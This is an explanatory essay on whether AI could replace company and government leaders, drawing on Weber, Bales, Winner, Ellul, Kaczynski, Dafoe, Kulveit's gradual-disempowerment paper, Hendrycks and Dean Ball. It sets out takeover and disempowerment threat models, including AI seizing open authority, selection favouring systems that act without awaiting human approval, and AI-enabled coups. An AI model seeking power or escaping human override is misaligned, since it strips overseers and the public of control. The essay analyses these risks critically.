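# Whether AI will replace human leaders, and whether society can resist the concentration of power

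## What leaders do, and the ways they could lose power to AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to replace human leaders by making the decisions that heads of companies, armies and governments make now. This possibility raises the question of whether societies can refuse, or later reverse, a technology that moves power to machines or to the few people who own them.

Modest versions of an AI leader already exist, at least in name. In September 2025 the Albanian government presented Diella, an AI-generated avatar, as its "minister" of public procurement (MIR Online, *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*). In November 2026 the company Skyfall AI announced a product that it markets as the world's first AI chief executive. The same month, *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* (Cawley, 2026) described a plan under which a business set up and run by AI would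 need only one human. People are still involved in all of these arrangements, but it is hard to say what they do.

Four terms recur in this debate. An AI agent makes plans based on a model of the world and carries them out to pursue an objective, which is roughly what the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls agentic planning in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Superintelligence, roughly as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is AI that is much better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what its developers or users intend. Carlsmith compares a misaligned system to an employee who steals from the company, rather than one who just gives a bad presentation.

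### Deciding, commanding obedience and answering for the result

A leader sets an organisation's direction, gives orders that its members follow, and answers for the result. Because one person usually does all three, they are easy to mistake for a single function. At Tarn Freight, an invented haulage company with 4,000 employees, the chief executive, Ruth Amsel, decides to close the northern depot. The depot manager and the payroll staff carry out her order, though several of them think it is a mistake. A year later, Tarn has lost its largest customer because of the closure, and the board, which can dismiss Amsel, calls her in to explain her decision.

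Deciding is the most open of these functions to software, because so much of it is gathering information, comparing options and writing up the choice. OpenExecutive, a free program, attempts to do this work. According to TechRadar's *It allows workers to experiment with the same logic their employers have*, its makers were developers who had reportedly lost their jobs in an "AI Transformation". The user talks to one AI executive, backed by eight specialist agents that cover roles such as strategy chief, operating chief and general counsel. The program draws on company documents and keeps a memory of earlier decisions. But it cannot sign a contract or accept responsibility, so a person still has to choose whether to act on its advice and take the blame if the advice is bad.

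Obedience is harder to automate because it depends on the followers. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) defined "imperative control" as the probability that a given group of people will obey a given command. He observed that rulers normally need a staff to carry out their policy, and that custom, affection and self-interest do not bind a staff reliably enough unless its members also believe that the ruler has a right to command. Making an AI system more intelligent does not by itself produce that belief.

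A company rule can give software's instructions some authority, though. If Tarn tells its drivers to follow the routing software, they are obeying Tarn when they follow it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) makes the general point that machine outputs can acquire authority through an organisation's rules, although the system does not hold authority as a human office-holder does. After a few months, the drivers may stop thinking about the rule. Weber used a separate term, discipline, for obedience that habit has made automatic.

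Answering for the result requires somebody whom others can call to account. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) defines authority as permission to commit an organisation, and accountability as the obligation to give an account to a forum that can question and evaluate conduct. A board can switch an AI system off, but it cannot sue or imprison it, so liability falls on a person or a company. For example, Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in February 2024, according to IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business*. This was a small-claims ruling on simple facts, and it binds only the parties. When many people and systems contribute to a decision,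 there may be no such obvious defendant. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes the resulting "responsibility gap", in which a decision has been made but nobody bears full responsibility for it.

An AI system could therefore take over Tarn's decisions without any change to the organisation chart, while the staff still obeyed Amsel and the board still held her to account.

### Power over people and power to do things

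Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever the basis for that probability. He considered this concept very broad, because almost any quality or circumstance can give someone power, and he distinguished it from authority. A big bank that can force smaller banks into a cartel has power over them, but it has authority only if its managers give them orders and can expect the smaller banks to obey because they were ordered to. Like the big bank, a frontier AI developer whose models other firms could not do without would be able to dictate terms to companies that had never agreed to obey it.

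Carlsmith uses a wider definition, on which power is whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, whether or not anyone resists. Money and computing capacity are both power in this sense. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses this definition to rebut the argument that people will lose power because AI systems will gain it. That argument assumes that whenever one party gains power, another loses it.

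The argument fails because the meaning of "power" changes partway through. Bales separates power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, from power-to, the capacity to do a wide range of things. If one party illegitimately holds power over another, the other is worse off by definition. But power-to can grow without making anyone else worse off. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and so can the patients. The reasons to expect AI systems to seek power are reasons to expect them to seek power-to, which helps with almost any goal. Even when people do lose from this, their loss need not equal the AI systems' gain, because the two sides may lose and gain different things that can't be measured in a common unit.

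At Tarn, software that plans shorter routes lets the company deliver more and gets the drivers home earlier, and nobody loses anything. If Tarn then lets the same software set shifts and pay, with no appeal, the drivers are subject to a power they cannot contest.

Gains in power-to can still do harm, because an AI system may acquire resources that people need or use what it has acquired to control them. Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss. Domination is subjection to illegitimate power. Incapacitation is the loss of the means to build a good life. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. It can happen without material hardship, and Bales imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy. He concludes that the most radical losses would require very strong assumptions, including that AI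 systems are far more capable than humans and have goals that span long periods and large scales. He calls the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and considers the matter unsettled.

### One company, three outcomes

People who warn that "AI will take over" may mean any of three things: an AI system openly holds authority, people keep their titles while AI makes the decisions, or a few people rule through AI. Any of these could happen at Tarn Freight, and the northern depot would close in every case.

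Suppose that Tarn's board passes a resolution that makes an AI system chief executive, and Amsel leaves. The order to close the depot goes out in the system's name, and the depot manager carries it out because it comes from the office entitled to give it. Weber's account of authority makes this more plausible. Under legal authority, people owe obedience to an impersonal legal order, and to the office-holder only within the limits of the office. Charismatic authority, which rests on devotion to an exceptional person, would be harder for a machine to inherit. The arrangement at Tarn is at least visible, and the board can repeal its resolution. An AI system might also seize open authority, which is what Bales means by takeover, and the board would then have no resolution to repeal.

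Neither Diella nor Skyfall's product is a case of this kind. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, said his government was delegating only rapid data processing to Diella, not the responsibility to govern or make final decisions, according to the Romanian outlet Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*. The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or aided a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. According to Skyfall AI's own press release, a human owner sets the direction for its AI chief executive. A title is poor evidence of who makes the decisions, whether an AI or a human holds it.

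Suppose instead that Amsel stays. An analyst finds that closing the depot will be profitable if the largest customer renews its contract in the spring. An AI system summarises the analysis accurately. The operations director turns the summary into a one-page briefing that omits this condition, and Amsel approves the closure. Hill describes chains like this, in which every contribution is competent but the final decision is still badly grounded. He calls the loss of conditions and doubts along the way "qualification attrition". It leaves a "formation–authorisation gap" between the grounds a sound decision needs and the grounds that the person authorising it can see and challenge.

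Hill offers this as a theory, without experimental evidence, and he grants that executives relied on other people's analysis long before AI. AI adds speed, volume and explanations that look complete. Some evidence suggests that decisions are moving away from the people who present them, but it comes from lower in the hierarchy. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) compares how AI systems fit into work in several fields. In healthcare, clinicians made the final decision and remained accountable for it. In finance, the system made the consequential decision and workers explained it to customers. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026) warns that accountability can look intact as long as a named person approves the decision, even when nobody can fully describe the process that shaped it.

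The difference between delegation and handover matters most in this version of Tarn. Delegation means letting an AI system make or prepare a decision while a person keeps the right to overrule it. Handover means giving AI systems authority that people no longer can, or no longer do, take back. Amsel is delegating as long as she can refuse a recommendation and sometimes does. If Tarn then dismisses the analysts who could have worked out an alternative, she can still refuse a recommendation but has nothing to replace it with. By then the handover has happened, though no one could say exactly when. Across a whole society, many small replacements like this would add up to gradual disempowerment, an idea that *human empowerment in an ai society* traces to a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues.

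In the last version, Amsel is more powerful than ever. She has replaced the depot managers, the finance department and the company's lawyers with AI agents that take instructions from her alone. When she orders the closure, nobody is left to object, stall, resign or call a board member, and the board sees only the figures her agents compile. Unlike Weber's ruler, she doesn't need a staff that believes in her. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, lists this as one of its mechanisms of entrenchment. Heads of state have had to rely on generals, intelligence services and senior officials, and company leaders on boards and executives, but loyal AI systems could let either kind of leader do without them. In a state, this could even allow a coup with few human accomplices.

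Power is concentrated when a small group can get its way on the decisions that matter and no one can check it. Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only if it meets three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result entrenches itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Tarn falls well short of this because its drivers can find other jobs and its customers can find other hauliers, but a government, or a company on which whole economies depended, might not. Better alignment doesn't protect against this either, because Amsel's rule depends on agents that reliably do what she intends.

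A remedy for one version of Tarn can be useless in another. A law requiring a human signature on every major decision would stop the board from appointing a machine. It would not help in the version where Amsel signs what she cannot judge, or in the one where she rules alone and would sign willingly. One version can also turn into another. A chief executive who has dismissed everyone able to contradict her may come to depend on her agents for judgement as well as execution, and it would then be unclear whether she or the agents were in control.

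### Where the positions part

People in this debate take five main positions. Some think societies cannot refuse a technology this useful. Others think competition will pass decisions to AI systems whether or not anyone wants it to. A third group expects a few people to hold power through AI. A fourth thinks none of this is inevitable, because societies can shape technologies and reject them. A fifth would welcome giving AI authority if it is aligned. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that withholding control from an aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

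Much of the disagreement is about facts: how much of a leader's work AI can do, whether people who delegate to it stay in control, what history shows about restraint, whether the public warnings since 2023 have slowed AI at all, and what control over its deployment would require. Restraint here means deliberately deciding not to build or use a technology, or to limit it, although someone would gain from it. Different camps can give the same answers to some of these questions. For example, those who fear rule by a few and those who fear a slow handover to machines can agree on almost everything AI is able to do, but disagree about whether the person at the top stays in control of it.

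## The case that societies cannot refuse a useful technology

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. In its strongest versions, even sensible people who believe the warnings about a technology may adopt it, because each of them is better off with it at the moment of choosing. If that is right, boards and ministers could agree with every warning about AI leaders and still install the systems.

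### Dependence and competition

Samuel Butler made an early version of this argument in June 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He proposed that machines were evolving much as animals do, with human use taking the place of natural selection. Much of the letter is a joke, but he noticed that more people every day were spending their lives tending machines, and he expected humans to end up as the machines' well-treated domestic animals. He proposed destroying every machine at once, and wrote that if anyone called this impossible, the objection would prove that human servitude had already begun.

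Butler's reply relies on the idea of dependence. A society depends on a technology when giving it up would do more harm than the society is willing or able to bear, and this can be true even if the machines have no wishes. The joke has a gap, though, because a country that could not survive the loss of all its machines might manage perfectly well without one of them. For example, a town that would starve without lorries doesn't necessarily need an AI system to dispatch them.

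He returned to the subject in the novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a scholar's treatise persuades a country to scrap every invention of the previous 271 years. The treatise adds that machines can't struggle against one another as animals do, so people do it for them, and anyone who fails to back the better machine falls behind. This competition explains why people adopted the machines they now depend on too much to give up.

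### How a choice becomes a necessity

Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people and injured 23 others with bombs between 1978 and 1995, described the process in his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995). When cars first appeared, nobody had to own one, and people who preferred to walk lost nothing. As cars multiplied, governments had to regulate traffic, and walkers had to wait at lights that served drivers. Cities spread out until many people lived too far from their jobs and shops to walk, so they needed motor transport even though no one had decided that they should.

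Tarn Freight, the invented haulage company, could go the same way with an AI system that assigns lorries to jobs. Tarn gains early by quoting prices in seconds and winning contracts from slower hauliers, who then buy similar systems whether they like them or not. Customers adapt to the technology too. Because deliveries now arrive within the hour, they stop keeping spare stock and turn their storerooms into shops. Dispatchers retire and nobody trains new ones, so the old skills disappear. Tarn's board could still vote to switch the system off, but rebuilding a lost trade and persuading customers to rebuild their storerooms would cost too much.

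Useful technologies are hard to refuse mainly because societies must change their surroundings to make them work. Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, a study of the idea that technology has escaped human control, calls this the technological imperative: "technologies are structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments." Anyone who wants a device to work must also supply whatever it needs. For a car, that includes factories, repair shops, fuel and highways. Winner quotes the historian David Landes on how such requirements multiplied during the industrial revolution. Textile machinery increased the demand for coal and steam engines, the engines required iron, and making iron took more coal. Moving these goods required railways and steamships, which used still more iron and coal. Countries trying to industrialise later made some of the necessary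 changes in advance by copying conditions in richer nations.

A technology's requirements also acquire moral force. Once people rely on electricity for heating and hospitals, anyone who opposes a new power station can look malicious or mad. People who warn about an established technology are in a weak position because those who depend on it hear the warning as a threat to their own welfare.

Still, the necessity Winner describes is conditional. People who want a certain result and have chosen a certain means must provide what that means requires. He compares having a technology to having a child, which commits the parents to a long series of further actions. But that commitment begins only once they have a child, so the argument doesn't show that a society had to adopt the technology in the first place.

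The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for the way a technology becomes harder to redirect as it grows. Drawing on the history of electric power, he argued that a young system is fairly open to influence from society. A large, mature system, backed by capital, trained staff and dependent industries, influences society more than society influences it. People can still redirect such a system if they are prepared to commit enough resources.

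Momentum creates a problem for regulators known as Collingridge's dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, regulators can change it cheaply but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. Winner gives the example of television, whose effects on children became a legitimate question for social science only after children had been watching it for almost thirty years. A regulator looking at Tarn's dispatching system in its first year would have little to go on except predictions. Ten years later, the regulator might have good evidence of harm, but the industry might no longer be able to operate without the system.

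The dilemma is weaker where people could have foreseen the harm. Winner points out that city governments could have anticipated rising noise and limited it before it damaged anyone's health. He thinks much of the ignorance was voluntary. Western societies expected new technologies to bring unplanned benefits and tolerated unplanned harms in return, which he calls "voluntary determinism". Even critics of technology felt obliged to respect this attitude. A National Academy of Sciences report on assessing new technologies, for example, repeatedly stated that its purpose was not to curb them. But societies that have chosen not to look for harms in advance could decide to start.

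Learning machines may also leave people less time to act. Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, wrote that the draughts-playing programs of his day could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training. People might eventually understand everything such a machine did, but perhaps only long after it had finished. An off switch is little use to people who don't yet know that anything is wrong. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

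Wiener believed that more capable machines were bringing Butler's catastrophe nearer, but his argument was about speed and control. He did not claim that people were bound to build or use such machines. He rejected the assumption that the faster people use new powers, the better, and he urged them to imagine where those powers might lead, advice that would be pointless if the outcome were already fixed.

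### Why the process does not stop by itself

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought that a society would keep adding technology even after it had enough. His explanation begins with a concept he called technique. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he defined it as all the methods that people have arrived at rationally and that are the most efficient available in every field of activity. It includes management and propaganda as well as machinery.

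The two features of technique that matter most here are automatism and self-augmentation. Heystee (2023) explains automatism in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*. Once people have calculated which method is most efficient, they have no personal decision left to make, just as they don't decide whether four is greater than three. *Technique and Control*, a book on Ellul's thought, describes self-augmentation, in which each successful technique creates problems that call for further techniques. Cars brought pollution, congestion and urban sprawl, and engineers and planners responded with more technology and more planning. Similarly, a company that receives thousands of contracts written by AI may need AI to read them.

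Ellul often wrote as if technique were an agent with a will. Heystee notes that Ellul did not mean this literally, since technique exists only in what people do and in the work of machines. If so, it matters who is doing the calculating and what they want, because efficiency depends on the goal. Tarn's managers, for example, have to decide whether their software should save fuel or shorten the drivers' day before it can find the best route.

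*Technique and Control* argues that Ellul also plays down the role of governments and businesses. The early development of the computer owed much to the Allied armies' need for artillery calculations in the Second World War. In sixteenth-century Europe, capitalists, churches, states and scholars each used the printing press for their own ends. If organisations like these drive innovation, changing their incentives should change its direction. Ellul's own history also allows for chance. According to Heystee, Ellul attributed the rise of modern technique to five conditions that happened to coincide around 1800, including population growth and a society unusually open to change.

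Winner gives organisations a larger part in his account. He describes "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. Organisations that run large technical systems may control their markets, influence their regulators, look for new missions, create the needs they serve, or announce a crisis that only they can solve. After the Moon landings, NASA's proposals ranged from a space shuttle to colonies in space, but its underlying argument was always that its team should be kept together. Rival defence establishments on two continents could each justify their growth by pointing to the other's.

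Reverse adaptation makes refusal harder, because the public has to work through regulators and legislators whom the technology's owners may already influence, and rely on forecasts that the owners may have written. Winner shows that these patterns were familiar in the United States in the 1970s, but he does not measure how often they decide the outcome. He also accepts that people choose and direct some technological changes.

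### Kaczynski on machines that make decisions

Kaczynski applied the idea of dependence to AI in his manifesto. He expected people to let machines make more of their decisions because the results were better, not to hand over power deliberately or have machines seize it. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would become too complex for humans to make intelligently. The newsletter Pessimists Archive summarises the last stage as a dependence so deep that turning off the system would be civilisational suicide.

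In a later book, *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), Kaczynski also argued that competition favours short-term advantage even when everyone can see the long-term cost. His argument concerns "self-propagating systems", such as nations and corporations, which tend to promote their own survival and spread. He imagined several rival kingdoms in a forest. Those that clear the most land can feed more people and raise larger armies. A king who spares his trees loses his kingdom before the damage from deforestation appears, so the reckless kingdoms take over the region, and eventually they all collapse.

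Pessimists Archive replies that Kaczynski's fears of mass unemployment had not come true by the time of his death in 2023, when more people had jobs than ever before. It adds that halting technological progress is almost never the answer. The employment figures count against his forecasts about work, but they are weak evidence about dependence, because a fully employed society can still be unable to do without its machines. One reader of the newsletter responded that a society could pause a few exceptionally dangerous technologies and let the rest continue. Kaczynski denied this because he believed modern technology was a unified system whose bad parts could not be removed without losing the good ones. His call to bring down the entire industrial system depends on this belief, which is much harder to defend than the claim that cars changed cities.

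### Competition among societies

Dependence can't explain why a society adopts a technology it doesn't yet depend on. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, proposed a version of technological determinism that can. He first separated claims that critics tend to dismiss together. One is that technology develops largely independently of what anyone intends. Another is that technology shapes society. A person can accept either claim without the other. For example, cars may have transformed cities even if different choices could have produced a different car.

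He then proposed a mechanism he called military–economic adaptationism. Societies adopt different technologies and institutions for many reasons, including religion and accident. When some combination of these makes a society richer or stronger in war, its rivals have to copy it or risk losing trade, territory or independence. Eventually, the societies that remain resemble one another in whatever affects wealth and military strength, even if their people would have preferred something else. This is selection pressure, the tendency of competition to preserve organisations whose practices give them an advantage, whatever anyone intended. It produces much of what Ellul described, without requiring technique to have a logic of its own.

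Dafoe claimed this only under certain conditions, the most important being the scale at which one looks. Researchers on the social construction of technology emphasise the disputes and accidents that could have gone another way, which a historian will find by studying a single laboratory or town for ten years. Over centuries and across continents, competition has time to remove many of those differences, so both kinds of researcher can be right. Tarn might refuse AI dispatching for five years because Ruth Amsel dislikes it, even if the haulage industry as a whole could not refuse it for fifty.

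The mechanism also needs competition strong enough to hurt those who hold out. *Technological Change and the International System*, by Helen Milner and Solstad, makes the related argument that states adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that competition between them makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption. This implies that leaders who feel safe should be in less of a hurry.

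### What would count against it

The thesis can easily become impossible to refute, because a determinist can say that any technology a society adopts was useful and any it refuses wasn't useful enough. To avoid this, one has to estimate a technology's advantage before seeing who adopts it. The claim is then that, where the advantage is large and rivalry is intense, societies that refuse the technology will eventually give in or lose ground. It would be evidence against the thesis if a state went without a decisive weapon for generations while its close rivals had it, and still kept its wealth and independence without an ally's protection.

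The thesis is much weaker where competition is weak. The people of Erewhon could destroy their machines partly because they lived behind a mountain range and had no industrial neighbours to fear. In *No True Scotland*, the Substack writer criticalmaas collects surprising cases of premodern societies taking different technological paths, and argues that more paths were viable than people tend to assume. Determinists can answer that many premodern societies faced few close rivals, and criticalmaas also asks how much such cases reveal about the modern era. The cases are better evidence against the claim that no society can refuse a useful technology than against the narrower claim that societies under intense competition cannot.

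Agreement between rivals is a more serious problem for the thesis. Kaczynski's cautious king loses because he alone spares his trees. If all the kings agreed to stop clearing land, and each could ride along the border and count the trees, none would gain an advantage by secretly cutting more. Governments agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, although the Soviet Union secretly went on developing them. A society that holds back alone may lose to its rivals, but competition does not rule out restraint that rivals share and can check.

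Delay can be worthwhile even if the thesis is true. "Eventually" may mean several decades, which a society can use to learn what Collingridge's regulators do not know at the start. A warning that only postponed a technology could still prevent much harm.

Competition might force Tarn to use AI advice without forcing it to give up Amsel's right to overrule that advice. It would create pressure for a full handover to AI only if her right to intervene were itself a handicap. The difference in speed that Wiener described could make it one. If Amsel needs two hours to approve a price and a rival's system needs two seconds, Tarn may lose the customer before she answers.

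## The case that competition will pass decisions to AI systems

If Tarn Freight is losing customers because it waits two hours for Ruth Amsel's decisions, the easiest fix is to let an AI system decide without asking her. Its competitors can reach the same conclusion about their own executives, so companies could hand decisions to AI systems even if nobody wants AI leaders.

Software has already taken over some management work. *machine organizations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of taxis. At an old taxi company, a dispatcher decided which driver to send to a customer. At Uber, software gives drivers their orders, and Tesla's Robotaxi has replaced the driver as well. The essay argues that coordinating an organisation consists of tasks, just as driving does, and that machines can take over those tasks one at a time. However, dispatching is very different from setting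 a company's direction, which people still do at both companies.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future in this piecemeal way, without any AI system seizing power. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want. The paper calls this "alignment", a word usually applied to single AI systems. People maintain it partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But the paper attributes most of it to the less visible fact that institutions can't run without people.

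They give the example of a cup of coffee, which someone can buy because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the buyer has earned money too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the United States' gross domestic product (GDP), and about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. Companies therefore have to sell things that people want, and pay people to make them.

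Governments need people as well. They tax citizens' earnings, recruit citizens as soldiers, and rely on most people to obey the law without force. The need for skilled workers and willing soldiers gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order.

States that live on oil suggest what happens when rulers need their citizens less. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without relying much on taxpayers. Kulveit makes this comparison in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*, saying that states that don't need their citizens are less likely to be democratic. Norway doesn't fit this pattern well, because it has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil and still taxes its citizens, so it may only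 show that good institutions can survive when the state needs people somewhat less. Pensioners don't fit well either. Most no longer work and none fight, yet governments court them because they vote. The theory can explain this only by adding that votes count because officials and soldiers, who are themselves people, act on the result.

The next step in the argument is that AI removes the need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers moved on to others. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. AI may come to do both, and would then also do the jobs that displaced workers would have moved into. Wages would disappear, leaving consumers with less to spend and governments with less to tax. One reason to doubt this is that labour's share of GDP has stayed steady through a century of automation. But that record would be a poor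 guide if AI could do nearly all mental work, since no earlier machine could.

Employers would have several reasons to switch to AI even if they liked their staff. They can copy a trained AI system for the cost of computing power, while a new employee takes years to train. They pay taxes on wages and must follow safety rules for workers, but face few such costs for software. Tarn could also run out of new dispatchers before the software is any good, simply because young people expect it to take over.

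### How the drift spreads

Institutions have always had some incentives to harm people. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to follow those incentives more effectively than people do. A media company that profits from compulsive viewing, for example, could use AI to test thousands of versions of a programme and keep the one that viewers find hardest to turn off.

In culture, ideas have depended on people, which has limited how much harm they can do. A creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community failed. AI systems that can write, select and spread ideas could keep such a creed going without human believers. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later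 models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. But the harm was small and the persona spread mostly through people, so Sydney is weak evidence that culture could evolve without them.

The paper argues that using the state to correct the economy, or voters to correct the state, can move the problem somewhere else. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, the citizens are no longer poor, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Companies can also use their profits to change the rules, as tobacco companies did when they spent decades influencing policy and public attitudes. The tobacco case also supports the other side, since many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned advertisements for them. But smokers and their doctors had decades to make their case, and governments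 never relied on tobacco companies to do the work of governing, as they might rely on AI companies.

How bad the result would be depends on whether people's disempowerment is relative or absolute. If it is relative, people may be richer than ever, living on investments or state payments, while their share of influence shrinks towards zero. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what the existing law is. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better means of making and sharing their art than before but little influence over the states they live in.

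In the absolute version, people struggle to meet their basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and companies stop making things that only people need. Food might be hard to afford even if entertainment were almost free. Bales would call this incapacitation, and the relative version disenfranchisement. Disenfranchisement leads to incapacitation only if someone or something also has a more profitable use for the land, and governments allow the sale. The relative version needs fewer assumptions and is harder to notice, because growth figures and living standards could keep improving.

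### Selection and dependence

The argument so far does not depend on AI systems seeking power, but Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gives a reason to expect that they will. In his slides *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2024), which share their title with his 2023 paper, he argues that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and may be a dominant force in AI development. He concludes that future AI agents will have selfish tendencies, which will erode human control.

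*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" to describe traits that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans, without implying feelings or motives. By that definition, an AI system behaves selfishly if it helps engineers build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand.

Suppose Tarn tries two dispatching programs. One pauses for a manager's decision in unclear cases, and the other acts on its best guess and keeps the lorries moving. Tarn's monthly figures look better with the second, so it buys that one, and so do other hauliers. The developer builds its next version from the program that sold. After a few rounds, hardly any program on the market pauses for a manager, although no customer intended to reduce its own control.

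Animals evolved intelligence together with a drive to survive, but engineers can build intelligence without that drive. *the selfish machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as the reassuring assumption that Hendrycks calls into question. The assumption is a fair reply to the first step of his argument. People also do much of the selecting, and they can select for obedience, as dog breeders have. Tarn's managers would buy the cautious program if they knew how much they were losing from the other program's guesses. Selection erodes control only where buyers cannot see the loss or care more about speed. Hendrycks also words his conclusion more strongly than the steps leading to it. He says that selection "may be" a dominant force, but that advanced AIs "will be" selfish.

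Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, explain why people might be unable to reverse the process after noticing it. In their account, AI systems start by writing emails and doing administrative work, then supervise departments, and eventually run supply chains too large for any person to manage. Companies need more AI to keep up with operations that AI already runs. People eventually become too dependent on the machines to switch them off, as Kaczynski predicted.

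The strategy's own advice illustrates the pressure. It warns that governments could come to rely on automated defences they cannot give up, yet it also describes carefully integrating AI into military command as increasingly essential. It doesn't estimate how quickly dependence would grow or when it would become irreversible. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that organisations should keep people involved at set stages of the work so that they notice problems and retain their skills. These stages take time, which puts an organisation at a disadvantage against a competitor that leaves them out.

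### A company that runs better without its managers

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, used the example of a single company to make the argument in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026. He adapted the lecture into OpenAI's essay *The Silent Consensus*, which gives his own views and not necessarily the company's. Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods better than human competitors, including those who use AI. If people only slow the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to let the AI systems make the decisions. If the same thing happens across the world economy, markets may come to serve the demands of machines at least as much as those of people.

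The argument depends mainly on the condition that the company beats even people who use AI. As long as a person with AI makes better decisions than AI alone, a company loses money by removing its managers, but once the person adds nothing, it saves money by removing them. The owners in Ball's example also give up control willingly, because it makes them richer, so a law against AI systems seizing control would not help.

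Ball describes this future in order to reject it. He uses the term "silent consensus" for the belief, which he finds widespread in the AI industry, that the end of human primacy is inevitable. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he argued that people who held this belief five or ten years ago would have expected AI as capable as today's to cause far more unemployment than it has. He conceded that he could be wrong, and said that if autonomous companies began to outcompete human-run ones, many basic tenets of liberalism might have to be abandoned. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of the lecture, reports that his possible remedies included restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. It objects that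 this would create a monopoly.

### What a difference in growth does

A small calculation shows how quickly companies like Ball's could come to dominate. Two groups of firms start out equal in size. People lead one group, which grows by 7% a year, and AI systems lead the other, which grows at a rate *g*. After *n* years, the human-led share of the total is:

1 / (1 + ((1 + *g*) / 1.07)^*n*)

If the AI-led firms grow by 10% a year, their size relative to the human-led firms rises by a factor of about 1.028 each year. Over 25 years this compounds to about 2, which leaves the human-led firms with a third of the total. If the AI-led firms grow by 30% a year, the yearly factor is about 1.215, which compounds to 7 in ten years and reduces the human-led share to an eighth. The human-led firms lose share even though they keep growing, more than fivefold over the 25 years and nearly twofold over the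 ten.

These results depend on the growth gap lasting. If the human-led firms learned to match their rivals' growth after five years, their share would stop falling at about 47% in the slower case and 27% in the faster one. The results also depend on the gap coming from the absence of human leaders, not just from the use of AI. If Tarn can run the same software and call on Amsel only for decisions that can wait two hours, it may grow almost as fast as a company with no human leader.

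The faster case also requires enough energy and customers for AI-led firms to grow by 30% a year for ten years, which would make them almost 14 times as large. If either ran short, these firms would have to slow down or take business from human-led firms, which would then grow by less than 7% a year. A firm's size is also only a rough measure of its power. If AI-led firms earned 10% a year and paid three percentage points of that to human shareholders, they would grow no faster than human-led firms, but the shareholders might still have no say in how the firms were run.

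A tax could close a small gap in growth rates more easily than a large one. Suppose that firms grow by reinvesting their profits, and that human-led firms grow 7% a year. If AI-led firms grow 10% a year, a 30% tax on their profits would cut that to 7%, and the two groups would stay equal. If AI-led firms grow 30% a year, the same tax would cut that only to 21%, and after ten years the human-led share would be 23% instead of 12.5%. Closing that gap completely would take a tax of about 77%. Kulveit and colleagues expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and if only some countries adopt it, the strongest economies may end up being those whose people have the least power.

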